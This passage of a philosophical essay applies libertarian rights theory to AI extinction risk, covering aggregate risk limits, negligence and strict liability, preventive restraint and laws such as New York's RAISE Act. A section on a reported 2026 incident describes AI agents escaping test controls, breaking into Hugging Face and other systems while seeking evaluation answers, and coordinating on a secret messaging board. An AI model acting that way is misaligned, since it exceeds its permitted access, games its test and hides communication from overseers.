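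1 − 0.998¹⁰ ≈ 1.98 per cent.

That is almost twice what a single firm is allowed to impose. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths rises from 16 million for one firm to about 158 million for all ten.

In the case of the skiers, a defender of limits can reasonably reply that each skier faces a 4 per cent chance of being shot while innocent, and nobody faces 7.8 per cent. Anyone who thinks that wrongs to different people don't add up can say that each skier's claim should be treated separately. This reply doesn't help with the ten firms, because they all endanger the same people, so every person alive faces the full 1.98 per cent.

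He could instead point out that there are ten firms and only one person with a rifle. A side constraint limits what each agent does, so he can consistently say that none of the ten has broken it. But then a single company that ran all ten systems would violate everyone's rights, and it could stop by splitting into ten companies. If the limit applied to each run separately, the company wouldn't violate anyone's rights even without splitting.

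Ignoring small risks altogether doesn't help. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, mentions the proposal that absolutist theories can give people enough guidance if they disregard sufficiently small chances of violating a duty. But someone who disregards ten such chances one at a time also disregards the total risk, even if that total is not small.

The state could apply the limit to the total. Five firms would then together impose a risk of 0.996 per cent, just inside the limit, and a sixth would raise it to 1.19 per cent. Five firms could operate and the other five could not, although all ten do the same thing. A full lift is a familiar example of this kind of limit, since the person who has to wait has done nothing worse than the people inside.

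Someone still has to decide who may proceed and who must wait. Nozick saw this problem in acts that are each too unlikely to cause harm to frighten anyone, but are dangerous in combination. He thought banning all of them would be too strict, yet he found nobody in a state of nature with the right to choose which could continue. A legislature can choose, for instance by lottery or by selling permits. A firm that operates under such a permit has its permission from the law, so it could hardly complain that a refusal took away a natural right.

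On Rothbard's theory of property, an airport built among empty fields acquires a right to the noise it makes there, so people who later build houses nearby have no complaint unless it gets louder. The first five laboratories cannot claim priority for their 0.2 per cent in the same way, because the people they endanger either were alive before any such laboratories existed or were born later without choosing to be exposed to the risk.

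A more promising approach looks at how the firm behaves instead of relying on a number. In *Are There Any Environmental Rights?*, Lercher (2007) argues for a right against pollution, understood as a right against negligent, reckless or intentional imposition of risk, together with a liberty to impose risk in other ways. A careful driver violates nobody's rights under this rule, but a drunk driver does, even if he hits no one. The rule also handles the ten firms fairly well, since a firm is not being careful if it knows that nine others have already created a risk of 1.8 per cent and adds its own 0.2 per cent because that figure looks small by itself.

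Some arbitrariness remains, since someone has to judge which risks a careful firm would take. But courts regularly make such judgments about drivers, doctors and builders. Lercher's rule also has an advantage over a numerical limit, because applying it involves the same questions about conduct that people ask when deciding who is to blame after something has gone wrong.

### Deaths that violate no right

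If an earthquake kills you, nobody has violated your rights. A state that cared only about minimising violations would therefore not count earthquake deaths. It also would not count deaths from an AI disaster that violated nobody's rights, so extinction would add nothing to the weighted total, instead of the 800 billion it seemed to add. Closing the firm would then be wrong if it violated the owners' rights even slightly. Stranger still, extinction would stop the total from ever rising again, because no one would be left to violate anyone's rights. Sen can avoid this result because his goal rights system may also count people's welfare. Someone who counts only violations has to show that the deaths would violate a right.

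Whether they would depends partly on what a violation requires of the developer. The law offers four standards:

- If a violation requires intent, he must mean to harm people or know that he will. Hardly any developer does.
- Recklessness requires less. He need only know of a serious risk that he has no good reason to take, and take it anyway.
- He is negligent if he fails to take the care that a reasonable person would take, even if the danger never crosses his mind.
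- Under strict liability, he answers for the harm however careful he was. Courts apply this standard to some abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives.

It is implausible that only intentional harms violate rights. A drunk driver who kills a child violates her rights, even though he meant her no harm. The remaining question is what a developer must know or neglect to violate someone's rights when his system does something he never told it to do.

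### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, for example, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls that should have kept them off the internet, and also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that they got into other outside organisations' systems.

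Nobody at OpenAI ordered the break-in at Hugging Face, and the agents' actions showed no sign of malice. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's investigation said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was fairly cautious. If only intentional acts violated rights, the break-in would have violated none of Hugging Face's rights.

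The other standards depend on what OpenAI knew. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour first appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the attack. OpenAI's technical report, as Axios describes it, shows that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on them. Missing a warning is usually a sign of negligence, while noticing one and carrying on is closer to recklessness. OpenAI had also run the models with reduced safeguards, which was a human decision regardless of what the models did afterwards.

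OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July and published its report on 26 August. It called the attack as much a failure of alignment (the fit between what its models do and what its developers want) as a failure of security. Both were OpenAI's job, so this comes close to accepting responsibility, but it doesn't admit legal liability. Calling the failure "systemic", as CyberScoop does, doesn't identify anyone who should have prevented it.

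OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, to review what had happened. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), it asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which covers the attack but not the earlier weeks in which the warnings appeared. The public therefore has an independent account of how the agents worked together on a secret messaging board, but has to rely largely on OpenAI to learn what the company knew beforehand. That knowledge matters more for deciding whether OpenAI was reckless.

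The case shows how people assign responsibility when an AI system does something nobody ordered. People asked what the developer had known and which safeguards it had removed, and the developer answered in those terms. None of this shows that extinction is likely, since the agents broke into computers but killed no one.

Since the attack, other developers that run a similar test behind similar controls can no longer claim they had no idea their agents might get out, so conduct that might have been negligent before July could now be reckless.

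### Whether the system breaks the chain of responsibility

A developer might object that the system made its own choices. The law often treats another person's free and deliberate act as breaking the causal chain between what you did and the harm that followed. Rothbard applies this idea even to incitement. In one of his examples, Green tells a crowd to burn, loot and kill, and they do. Rothbard holds that Green is not responsible for any of it, because each member of the crowd was free to ignore him. If a man who calls for murder isn't responsible for the murders, it seems unfair to blame a developer who only set his system a test.

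But Green is a speaker with no control over his audience. Rothbard treats the leader of a criminal gang differently, since the leader plans the crimes and tells the others when to begin. Unlike the gang leader, a developer doesn't want the crime, but he has far more control than Green because he trained the system, chose its task, supplied the computers it runs on and could have switched it off.

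An employer is a closer comparison. The legal scholar William Prosser, whom Rothbard quotes, explains that an employer is generally liable for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of his work, even if the employer has forbidden them. If a shop tells its clerk never to load a gun while showing it to a customer, and he loads one to make a sale, the shop is liable for the result. The shop avoids liability only if the clerk has gone off "on a frolic of his own".

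OpenAI has said that its models acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem" and that their actions did not fit the goals of their assigned tasks. Under the rule for employers, the company would be responsible even if both statements are true, because the clerk who loads the gun is also doing his job in a forbidden way. A system that killed everyone in pursuit of a goal nobody gave it would look more like an employee on a frolic.

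Rothbard rejects the rule for employers because it makes one man pay for another man's wrong. This objection is fair if someone else committed the wrong, but an AI system may not be capable of having duties, and a thing without duties can't wrong anyone. In that case, the developer can't blame anyone else, and has killed people with a machine much as he might have killed them with dynamite. If the system does have duties, it has violated the victims' rights itself. The developer may then be less to blame, but a state that minimises rights violations would still count the deaths, because it counts violations no matter who commits them.

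The hardest case lies between these two, where a system is independent enough that nobody controls it but is no more responsible for its actions than a dog. When a dog attacks someone, people ask what its owner knew about it and why it was loose. If he had no reason to expect an attack and had taken proper care, they may conclude that it was an accident. A developer could call deaths caused by his system an accident only if he had no reason to think it might kill people, which is hard to claim after years of public warnings, some from people in his own industry.

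He may have more success by pointing out how many people were involved. Rothbard says that only individuals act, never corporations, and that each individual is responsible only for his own actions. In a large laboratory, one employee may have seen a warning, another may have removed a safeguard and a third may have started the run. Perhaps none of them knew enough to be reckless. But someone decided how warnings would reach the people in charge, and a firm that arranges things so that nobody ever has all the relevant information has at least been negligent.

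### Strict liability before a catastrophe

Courts could avoid many of these questions by holding developers strictly liable. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, so a victim would not need to prove that the developer was careless. This matters because a developer can follow every known precaution and still cause a disaster if nobody yet knows how to make such systems safe.

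Liability for extinction itself would be useless because nobody would be left to collect. Weil therefore wants courts to award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. If a firm's system has a 0.2 per cent chance of killing everyone, and each life is worth an invented $1 million, the expected loss is $16 trillion. If the firm can expect to cause 20 smaller accidents of the same kind first, the extra damages for each have to be $800 billion. One award would ruin most companies, so Weil would also require developers to carry insurance. An insurer who believed the figures would charge so much that few firms could afford to continue.

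A court might make such an award after an accident like the attack on Hugging Face, if it decided that the same loss of control could have caused far more harm. If no small accident happens before one that causes extinction, the developer never pays anything.

Someone can also be strictly liable for a harm without having violated anyone's rights. A builder who uses explosives with great care and still breaks a window has to pay for it, but he may have done nothing wrong. If so, in Thomson's terms, he has infringed the owner's claim without violating it. Weil's proposal could give developers a strong reason to avoid killing people, but making them liable for a blameless disaster would not by itself make the disaster a violation of rights.

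Whether the wrong lies in the harm or in the risk matters for a state that has to act in advance. If one of the ten firms eventually kills everyone, Rothbard would say that only that firm was an aggressor, but nobody could have known which firm it was in time to stop it. On Lercher's account, all ten violate rights as soon as they recklessly put people in danger, and the state may stop each firm for what it is already doing. That reasoning does not extend to a firm whose system is harmless, even if inspectors cannot tell the system apart from a deadly one.

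## What regulation does to people who threaten no one

Suppose officials know that one of ten firms is about to kill everyone, but they can't find out which. Closing all ten raises the paradox of deontology again, because only one of them was going to violate anyone's rights. If the other nine have a right to run their systems, the ban infringes that right to prevent much worse violations by another firm, and a strict side constraint forbids that.

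The nine have less to complain about than the jailed engineer, because the ban doesn't use them. They are more like healthy passengers whom a port keeps aboard a ship because one person on it has the plague. The port gains nothing from their presence, but they can't go ashore even though they have done nothing wrong. A real ban would also affect chip makers, users of the firms' products and taxpayers who pay for the inspectors. How many harmless people a law restricts, and how badly, depends heavily on the kind of law.

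### From filing reports to handing over chips

The lightest laws require firms to tell the government what they are doing. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places its heaviest duties on developers with revenues above $500 million a year. These developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, and send it regular summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, including a model evading its developer's control.

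Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state opened a registration portal for developers on 10 November, Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect in 2027 and adds independent compliance audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

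These laws burden the nine harmless firms as much as the tenth, but it isn't obvious that they violate a libertarian right. New York forbids developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and even a minimal state may forbid fraud. Compulsory publication is harder to defend, since a firm that has harmed nobody could say it owes nobody an explanation. But the burden is fairly small, because developers may black out trade secrets. An audit intrudes more, because outsiders examine the firm's conduct.

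Ordinary users are mostly outside these duties. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that a business doesn't become subject to the developer requirements just by buying an AI application. But New York's Attorney General announced a new AI enforcement unit on 17 November, and Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) warns that companies that deploy or use AI face enforcement too, partly because the unit will also draw on older privacy and consumer protection laws.

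New York's law also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating one of these models in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the regulator's costs. This resembles a licence, but the Act doesn't let the regulator reject a complete and truthful statement because the model seems dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day on top of the unpaid share. The daily penalty adds up to $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue of any firm large enough to owe it.

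A true licensing scheme would limit a harmless firm's liberty much more than a reporting duty does, because the firm couldn't start until it had satisfied an official that its system was safe. The EU's AI Act falls between the two. A firm doesn't need a licence to release a general-purpose model, but the European Commission can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall one. If the Commission uses this power against a single model on good evidence, the intervention resembles the single order and leaves the other nine firms alone.

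Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has proposed a draft treaty that would restrict far more people. It covers the specialised chips that train and run large AI systems, so it would affect chip makers, everyone who owns such chips and everyone who uses the systems. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky wants a limit on AI capabilities drawn "sharply and conservatively", because nobody knows how much further developers can go before something disastrous happens. Such a limit will almost certainly stop some systems that would have been harmless.

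Yudkowsky accepts much of the libertarian case against regulation. If a product endangers only customers who know the risks, he would by default leave the matter to them and the company. If it endangers bystanders, he would let different cities or countries try different laws, and he would call for treaties only if it kills people on the other side of the world. This is a sensible way to decide who should regulate a deadly product, but it leaves open what anyone may do about a harmless product that resembles a deadly one.

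### The right to compute

Montana's 2025 Right to Compute Act treats the private ownership and use of computers as a matter of property and free expression. The government may restrict their use for lawful purposes only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest in public health or safety.

Preventing extinction is surely a compelling interest, so a law of this kind would not protect the one dangerous firm from the single order. It is more doubtful whether the general ban would survive. The nine harmless firms could argue that the ban isn't narrowly tailored, because nine tenths of its targets threaten nobody. The state could reply that no narrower measure would work as long as nobody can tell which firm is dangerous. The statute puts the burden of proof on the government, but it doesn't settle which side is right. It also can't stop Congress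 from passing a national law.

If people have a moral right to compute, it is most plausibly just the general right to use your own property as you like without endangering others. That right isn't specific to computers, and a developer who relies on it must also claim that his system is safe. A film studio that uses the same chips to draw cartoons can claim much more easily that its use is safe.

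### Restraining people before they do harm

Nozick uses "preventive restraint" to mean any restriction on people that aims to lessen the risk that they will violate others' rights. His examples include gun control and making someone report to an official once a week. On this definition, New York's reporting duties would be a mild form of preventive restraint.

He doesn't think such a restriction is unjust merely because the person might have turned out to be harmless. Legal systems forbid private punishment because it is risky, even though some private avengers would have punished the right person. Anyone who thinks the state may never restrict people as a precaution would therefore have to reject legal systems too.

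Nozick cares more about whether someone must still make a wrong decision before any harm occurs. Suppose country Y is about to spin a roulette wheel that gives it a 2.5 per cent chance of inflicting the damage of war on country X. X may attack first in self-defence. Suppose instead that Y is only building up its army, and neutral experts put the chance that it will attack X at the same 2.5 per cent. X may not attack, because Y would still have to decide to start a war. Nozick therefore suggests that nobody may prohibit an act that can cause harm only if the agent later makes another wrong decision, except when the agent plans the act as a step towards that wrong. He doesn't offer a theory of why the distinction matters, because he thinks his argument for the state doesn't need one.

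This principle seems to protect firms that are only buying chips or training modest models. Like someone building up an army, they would have to do something much more dangerous later before anyone died. If the principle does protect them, it rules out most of the draft treaty.

But one of Nozick's ways of stating the principle gives a different result for AI laboratories. He asks whether the act would still be wrong if the agent were unalterably set against the later wrong decision. A country that would never start a war can keep a large army without endangering its neighbours. A laboratory that would never knowingly endanger anyone may still kill everyone if it keeps making its systems more capable, because it doesn't know where the danger begins and could pass that point without ever deciding to do wrong. The film studio is not going to build a superintelligence by accident. So the principle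 lets a state stop laboratories from making their systems more capable, but it doesn't let a state take chips away from everybody who has them.

Nozick's principle also gives some protection to chip makers. He notes that the principle, as he first states it, would protect acts that only make it easier for others to do wrong, such as publishing the plans of banks' alarm systems. Selling chips to ten firms looks similar if the seller has no reason to think any of them is dangerous. A seller who supplies all ten knowing that one will kill everyone has a much weaker case.

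A supporter of the treaty could reply that chips are easy to resell, and that once a dangerous firm has them it may be too late to stop the firm. Nozick considers a similar objection about letting a rival grow stronger, and answers that it is "not absurd" to make people wait, even if waiting leaves them less able to defend themselves. That answer is much harder to accept when they may all be dead before they can act. But how bad the result would be doesn't show that the film studio has done anything to lose its claim to its chips.

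### Harmless firms that nobody can tell apart

In the general ban, all ten firms are about to start their systems, and the tenth system will kill everyone without anyone making a further decision. Nozick's principle therefore doesn't protect the tenth firm. But the other nine systems are harmless, and the state would leave them alone if it knew which they were. It would be strange if a firm lost its rights just because officials couldn't tell that its system was harmless. If your twin brother robs a bank and the police can't tell the two of you apart, that doesn't make you liable to imprisonment.

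The firm's own knowledge matters more. Suppose its engineers know that one of the ten systems will kill everyone, but can't tell any better than the inspectors whether it is theirs. As far as they know, starting their system has a 10 per cent chance of killing eight billion people, or an expected 800 million deaths. If it turns out to be harmless, they were lucky, like a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone.

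Nozick's principle about border crossings counts against this firm, just as it counts against a citizen who attacks a laboratory on a hunch. The firm hasn't made sure that its system is harmless, and it knows that running the system will kill people if it isn't.

Someone who acts wrongly can still have a claim to be left alone. You may be wrong to insult your cousin at dinner, but the state may not arrest you for it. Putting other people's lives in danger is different. Nozick thinks that others may stop a person who punishes people by a very unreliable method (his example is consulting tea leaves), even if he does it only once every ten years, without waiting to see whether he picks an innocent man. By the same reasoning, the state may stop a firm gambling with everyone's lives, even if the gamble would have turned out well. On this view, the firm is liable to restraint because of its own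 recklessness, not because of the state's ignorance.

The ban does seem to infringe the claim of a firm that has excellent evidence that its system is safe but can't get the inspectors to understand the evidence. Given what the firm knows, it isn't taking an unreasonable risk, and only the officials' ignorance counts against it. It is like a passenger who knows he is immune to the plague but has lost the certificate. A strict believer in side constraints should object to the ban in this case. The film studio under the draft treaty has the same complaint, because it knows that it isn't training a superintelligence, even if the state doesn't know this.

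A firm that could convince the inspectors but refuses to show them its evidence has a weaker complaint. The state also can't justify a restriction by its own ignorance if it could easily have learned the facts. If a week of inspections would identify the deadly system, closing all ten firms for good is unnecessary. This is a strong argument for the lighter laws, because a duty to report or to admit auditors burdens all ten firms a little but may save the nine harmless ones from a ban.

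### Paying the people who are restrained

Nozick considers an epileptic who is banned from driving but might have driven all his life without hurting anyone. Officials can't identify such drivers in advance, but Nozick asks why a harmless one should "bear the full burden of our inability". He answers that people who forbid a risky activity to make themselves safer must compensate those the ban disadvantages.

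Nozick argues that the public may have a right to forbid a dangerous activity only if it compensates the people it stops. He is replying to the objection that the public either has a right to forbid the activity and owes nothing, or has no such right and shouldn't forbid it. He denies that his view is just a compromise between these two positions. The dangerous person might harm others and also might not, and he thinks both facts have to count.

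The payment may be much smaller than the firm's losses. The public has to compensate people only for any disadvantage they suffer compared with other people's normal situation, so the manufacturer who loses his most profitable process gets nothing, while someone who loses his only way of earning a living might be owed something. If the state closes the nine firms, a company with other software to sell would probably get no money, but an engineer who could do no other work might get some.

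Nozick's principle is a little unfair to the firm that knows its system is safe. Compensation under it depends on how much the prohibition disadvantages people, regardless of how good their evidence was, so a careful firm with other products would get nothing, while a reckless one that depended entirely on its model might be paid. It would make more sense to pay the careful firm for its losses, since it is the one whose claim the ban infringes.

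The state could instead offer each firm money to stop and let it name its price. But only a firm can sell its own restraint, so each could demand an enormous sum. Nozick sees no reason why a firm should be able to charge what a monopolist would. He adds that the price would be lower if the aim were only to bring the total danger below some limit. If each of ten firms carried a 0.2 per cent risk and the limit were 1 per cent, for example, the state would need only five of them to stop, and they would have to compete for the money. Under the general ban they wouldn't have to compete, because the state has to stop every firm to be sure of stopping the deadly one.

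Locking people up because they might be dangerous would be far more expensive. Nozick thinks the public might have to compensate them by providing a fenced area with resort hotels, pleasant enough that other people would try to get in. He concludes that the duty to compensate leaves little if any room for legitimate preventive restraint. But closing a computer cluster leaves its staff free to go home and look for other jobs, so the duty is much easier to meet. The draft treaty might meet part of it by letting harmless users, such as the film studio, keep using their chips under supervision.

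New York makes large developers pay for their own supervision. This spares taxpayers most of the regulator's costs, which should please a libertarian who objects to making some citizens pay for the protection of others. The charge is harder to justify to a large developer that threatens nobody, although its share is probably small compared with its revenue.

### Agreeing to be bound

Some developers may not need compensation, because they want the rules. In 2026, employees of AI firms asked for a way to pace development, and OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. Someone who freely agrees to a restriction gives up his claim against it, so the state does not wrong him by imposing it.

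This covers less than it might seem to. Employees can accept limits on their own work, but they can't waive the rights of the firm's owners. OpenAI can waive its own rights, but asking for national rules doesn't mean agreeing to whatever rules a government chooses, and a company that wants reporting duties hasn't agreed to close. Nor can it consent for its rivals. They may suspect that a rich company welcomes expensive rules because smaller ones can't afford them. (New York partly avoids this by reserving its heaviest duties for large developers.)

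A firm that agrees to be bound will most likely do so on condition that everyone else is bound too. Suppose eight of the nine harmless firms agree on this condition, while the ninth and the deadly firm refuse. The state can meet the condition only by forcing those two to stop. Once it does, the eight have what they asked for, and the deadly firm has no claim against being stopped, so at most one harmless firm, rather than nine, can complain that the state has infringed its rights.

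That firm may have a good selfish reason to refuse. Nozick points out that if everyone else cuts back far enough to make the total risk acceptable, the person who stays out can carry on as before and still benefit from the others' restraint.

Many people would call this unfair. Herbert Hart proposed that if people limit their own liberty in a joint scheme that benefits everyone, those who benefit have to accept the same limits. Nozick rejects this principle because he thinks other people can't put you in their debt just by giving you things. He imagines that your neighbours set up a public address system and take turns to entertain the street for a day each. You have sometimes opened your window to listen. When your turn comes, he says, you don't have to give up your day, because nobody asked you whether the entertainment was worth it.

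The harmless firm gets much more from its rivals' restraint than the few songs in Nozick's example, because without a ban its owners would die. Nozick says the principle of fairness would be objectionable even if it covered only schemes whose benefits to a person outweighed the burdens, since that person might benefit much less than others do or prefer a different scheme. He seems right that the benefit doesn't give others a claim on the firm. If everyone knew that its system was safe, its rivals' sacrifice would be no reason to close it, and closing it would make nobody safer. A better argument for closing it is that the firm can't show its system isn't the deadly one, which would apply even if no other firm had agreed to anything.

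### Cures that arrive late

A ban on harmless systems could also hurt people who have never heard of the firms. Suppose one of the nine would have found a drug for a kind of cancer, and a patient dies of that cancer a year before researchers find the drug without AI. It isn't clear whether the state has wronged her or only failed to help her.

Supporters of regulation can say that nobody has a right to the results of a scientist's future work. If a scientist retires early, a patient who would have benefited from his work can't sue him, though she could sue a factory whose fumes gave her cancer. Opponents reply that the state, unlike the retired scientist, uses force to stop people who are willing to help. They can compare it to a gunman who keeps a surgeon out of the operating theatre and so wrongs the patient who dies there.

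The opponents are right that blocking help is worse than not offering it. But whether blocking it wrongs the patient depends on whether the rescuer was entitled to give it. Someone who stops a surgeon from cutting a kidney out of an unwilling man doesn't wrong the patient who needed the kidney. Likewise, a patient awaiting a cure has no claim that a firm should look for it by gambling with everyone's lives. So the state doesn't wrong her by stopping a firm whose system is deadly, or one that can't tell whether its system is deadly. If the state stops a firm that knows its system is safe, it blocks help the firm was free to give, and she has a real complaint. Her complaint still seems weaker than that of the gunman's victim, because the firm had not begun to treat her and could have dropped the research without wronging her.

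The patient's death matters even if nobody wronged her, and Sen's goal rights system could count it against the ban. Some opponents of delay suspect that its supporters care so much about the huge number of people who might live in the future that they give little weight to patients alive today. The argument from rights concerns only the eight billion people alive now, and the patient is among those the tenth firm would kill.

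## Whether regulation would lower the number of violations

Someone who thinks the state should minimise rights violations can support a law against dangerous AI only if the law would lower the weighted total of violations. A forecast of the law's effect also matters to anyone who thinks side constraints give way when respecting them would do enough harm, because a harm the law wouldn't prevent is no reason to break a constraint. A strict believer in constraints can reject the scapegoat without this forecast, but even she needs part of it to defend the single order, because defensive force has to be necessary.

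### What the count includes

Extinction would kill about 8.2 billion people. If a developer recklessly caused it, each death would plausibly count as a violation. It is much less clear whether the count should also include people who would have been born later.

The philosopher Michael Huemer estimated how many of them there might be. Huemer (2020), in *The Case for Tyranny*, supposes that humanity lasts another million years, with an average population of eight billion and an average life of 80 years. That gives

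8 billion × 1,000,000 ÷ 80 = 100 trillion future lives.

He says the numbers are guesses. If they are roughly right, a decision with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction has an expected death toll of 100 million, even though most people would laugh at anyone who worried about so small a chance.

Philosophers dispute whether anyone can owe anything to people who will never exist. If humanity dies out in 2040, nobody will be born in 2140 to have a right. But if you bury a bomb that kills a child a century from now, you wrong her even if you die before she is born, because she will exist. Huemer's argument doesn't depend on settling this dispute. He assumes only that intelligent life is extremely valuable, which is a reason to want more people to live whether or not they have a right to be born.

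Counting future people can also give a strange result for a state that aims only to minimise rights violations. Suppose that humanity survives and one in a thousand of the 100 trillion future people is murdered. That would be 100 billion murders, about 12 times as many killings as extinction would involve today, so the state would have a reason to let the dangerous firm go ahead. A right to be born would reverse this result, because extinction would violate that right 100 trillion times. But a couple who decided against having a third child would then also violate somebody's rights.

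It seems more sensible for the state to count only violations of the rights of people alive now. This suits a government whose job is to protect particular people, and it means that preventing later murders doesn't count in favour of extinction. But it leaves out the loss of a long future, which many people think makes extinction so much worse than other disasters. They can still give that loss as a further reason for regulation, as Sen's goal rights system would allow, but the reason wouldn't be based on anyone's rights.

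### A worked example

Suppose a law restricts the liberty of 100,000 people, most of whom threaten nobody, and lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Both numbers are invented. The law prevents

0.001 × 8.2 billion = 8.2 million expected deaths.

That is 82 for each person it restricts. The restrictions would cancel the benefit only if restricting one person were as bad as killing 82 people. Hardly anyone thinks that stopping an engineer from training a model is as bad as killing one person.

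The weights in the earlier example of the general ban were 100 for a killing and 1 for stopping someone from doing work he has a right to do. With those weights, the law removes 820 million from the expected total and adds 100,000. The law would break even if it lowered the risk by 1 in 8.2 million.

The general rule is easy to state. Let *N* be the number of people at risk, *R* the number the law restricts, *d* the reduction in risk, and *w* the gravity of one restriction measured in killings. The law lowers the total if

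*w* < *d* × *N* ÷ *R*.

When a law restricts only a few people, almost any reduction in risk is enough to lower the total. When it restricts everyone, it burdens as many people as it protects, so *N* and *R* cancel out and the condition becomes *w* < *d*, however many lives are at stake. A law that put the whole world under constant surveillance to reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points would raise the total if watching a person were more than a thousandth as bad as killing him.

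All of this assumes that the law reduces the risk. If it doesn't change the risk, it restricts 100,000 people and prevents nothing. If it raises the risk by 0.1 percentage points, it also adds 8.2 million expected deaths.

Often nobody will be sure whether a law would lower or raise the risk of extinction. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that it lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 40 per cent chance that it raises it by the same amount. On average, the law lowers the risk by 0.02 points, which prevents 1.64 million expected deaths. If the chances are 49 and 51 per cent instead, the law causes 164,000 expected deaths. So for a law with few targets, someone who minimises violations should care much more about whether it would lower the risk than about how much liberty it takes away.

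### Estimates of the risk

A law can't remove more risk than there is, so its benefit depends partly on how large the risk might be. One reader of Soares priced apocalypse insurance using a risk estimate of 0.38 per cent, taken from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were subject experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. They worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the tournament counted a world population below 5,000 as extinction.

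AI Impacts, a research group, instead surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences and journals. It asks for the probability that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023, 1,321 researchers answered that question, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, about a tenth replied, and the group analysed the answers of 1,580.

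The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of experts. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the experts estimated the chance that AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of people within five years. They gave separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

| Source | Who answered, and when | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
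| Hadshar | Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Hadshar | AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% |
| Portfolio | AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Experts, May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

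Only the 2022 tournament asked about extinction alone. The surveyed researchers' 10 per cent also covers outcomes in which people permanently lose control of their future but might still be alive, so multiplying it by 8.2 billion would not give the expected number of killings.

The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is also out of date. They stopped forecasting a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and they more than quadrupled their estimates when asked to suppose that very advanced AI would arrive by 2070. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, their median date for it is 2047. The definitions and people differ between the two surveys, so we can't simply correct the old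 figure, but superforecasters would probably give a higher one today.

The superforecasters also underestimated how fast AI would improve. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's now-resolved questions. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to what happened, and the experts 24.6 per cent. This doesn't show that the experts are right about extinction, because across all the participants, accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with views about long-term risk.

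More discussion may not settle the matter. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, another Forecasting Research Institute project, 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together to find the questions that divided them. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent, and neither moved much towards the other.

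### What the estimates can show

The results of surveys like these depend heavily on who answers and how the question is worded. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a median estimate of about 50 per cent, probably in large part because people worried about AI are more likely to attend. In the December 2024 survey, the median date by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but it was 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation. The two questions sound nearly the same, and Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey could not fully explain the gap.

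Some AI researchers also give high estimates of the risk. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction from AI within ten years above 10 per cent, according to Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that 10 per cent didn't seem unreasonable but added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it," as quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

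In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Her objection is fair against anyone who presents the 10 per cent estimate as a scientific finding. It is weaker against someone deciding whether to pass a law, because a government that leaves developers alone is also relying on a guess about the risk.

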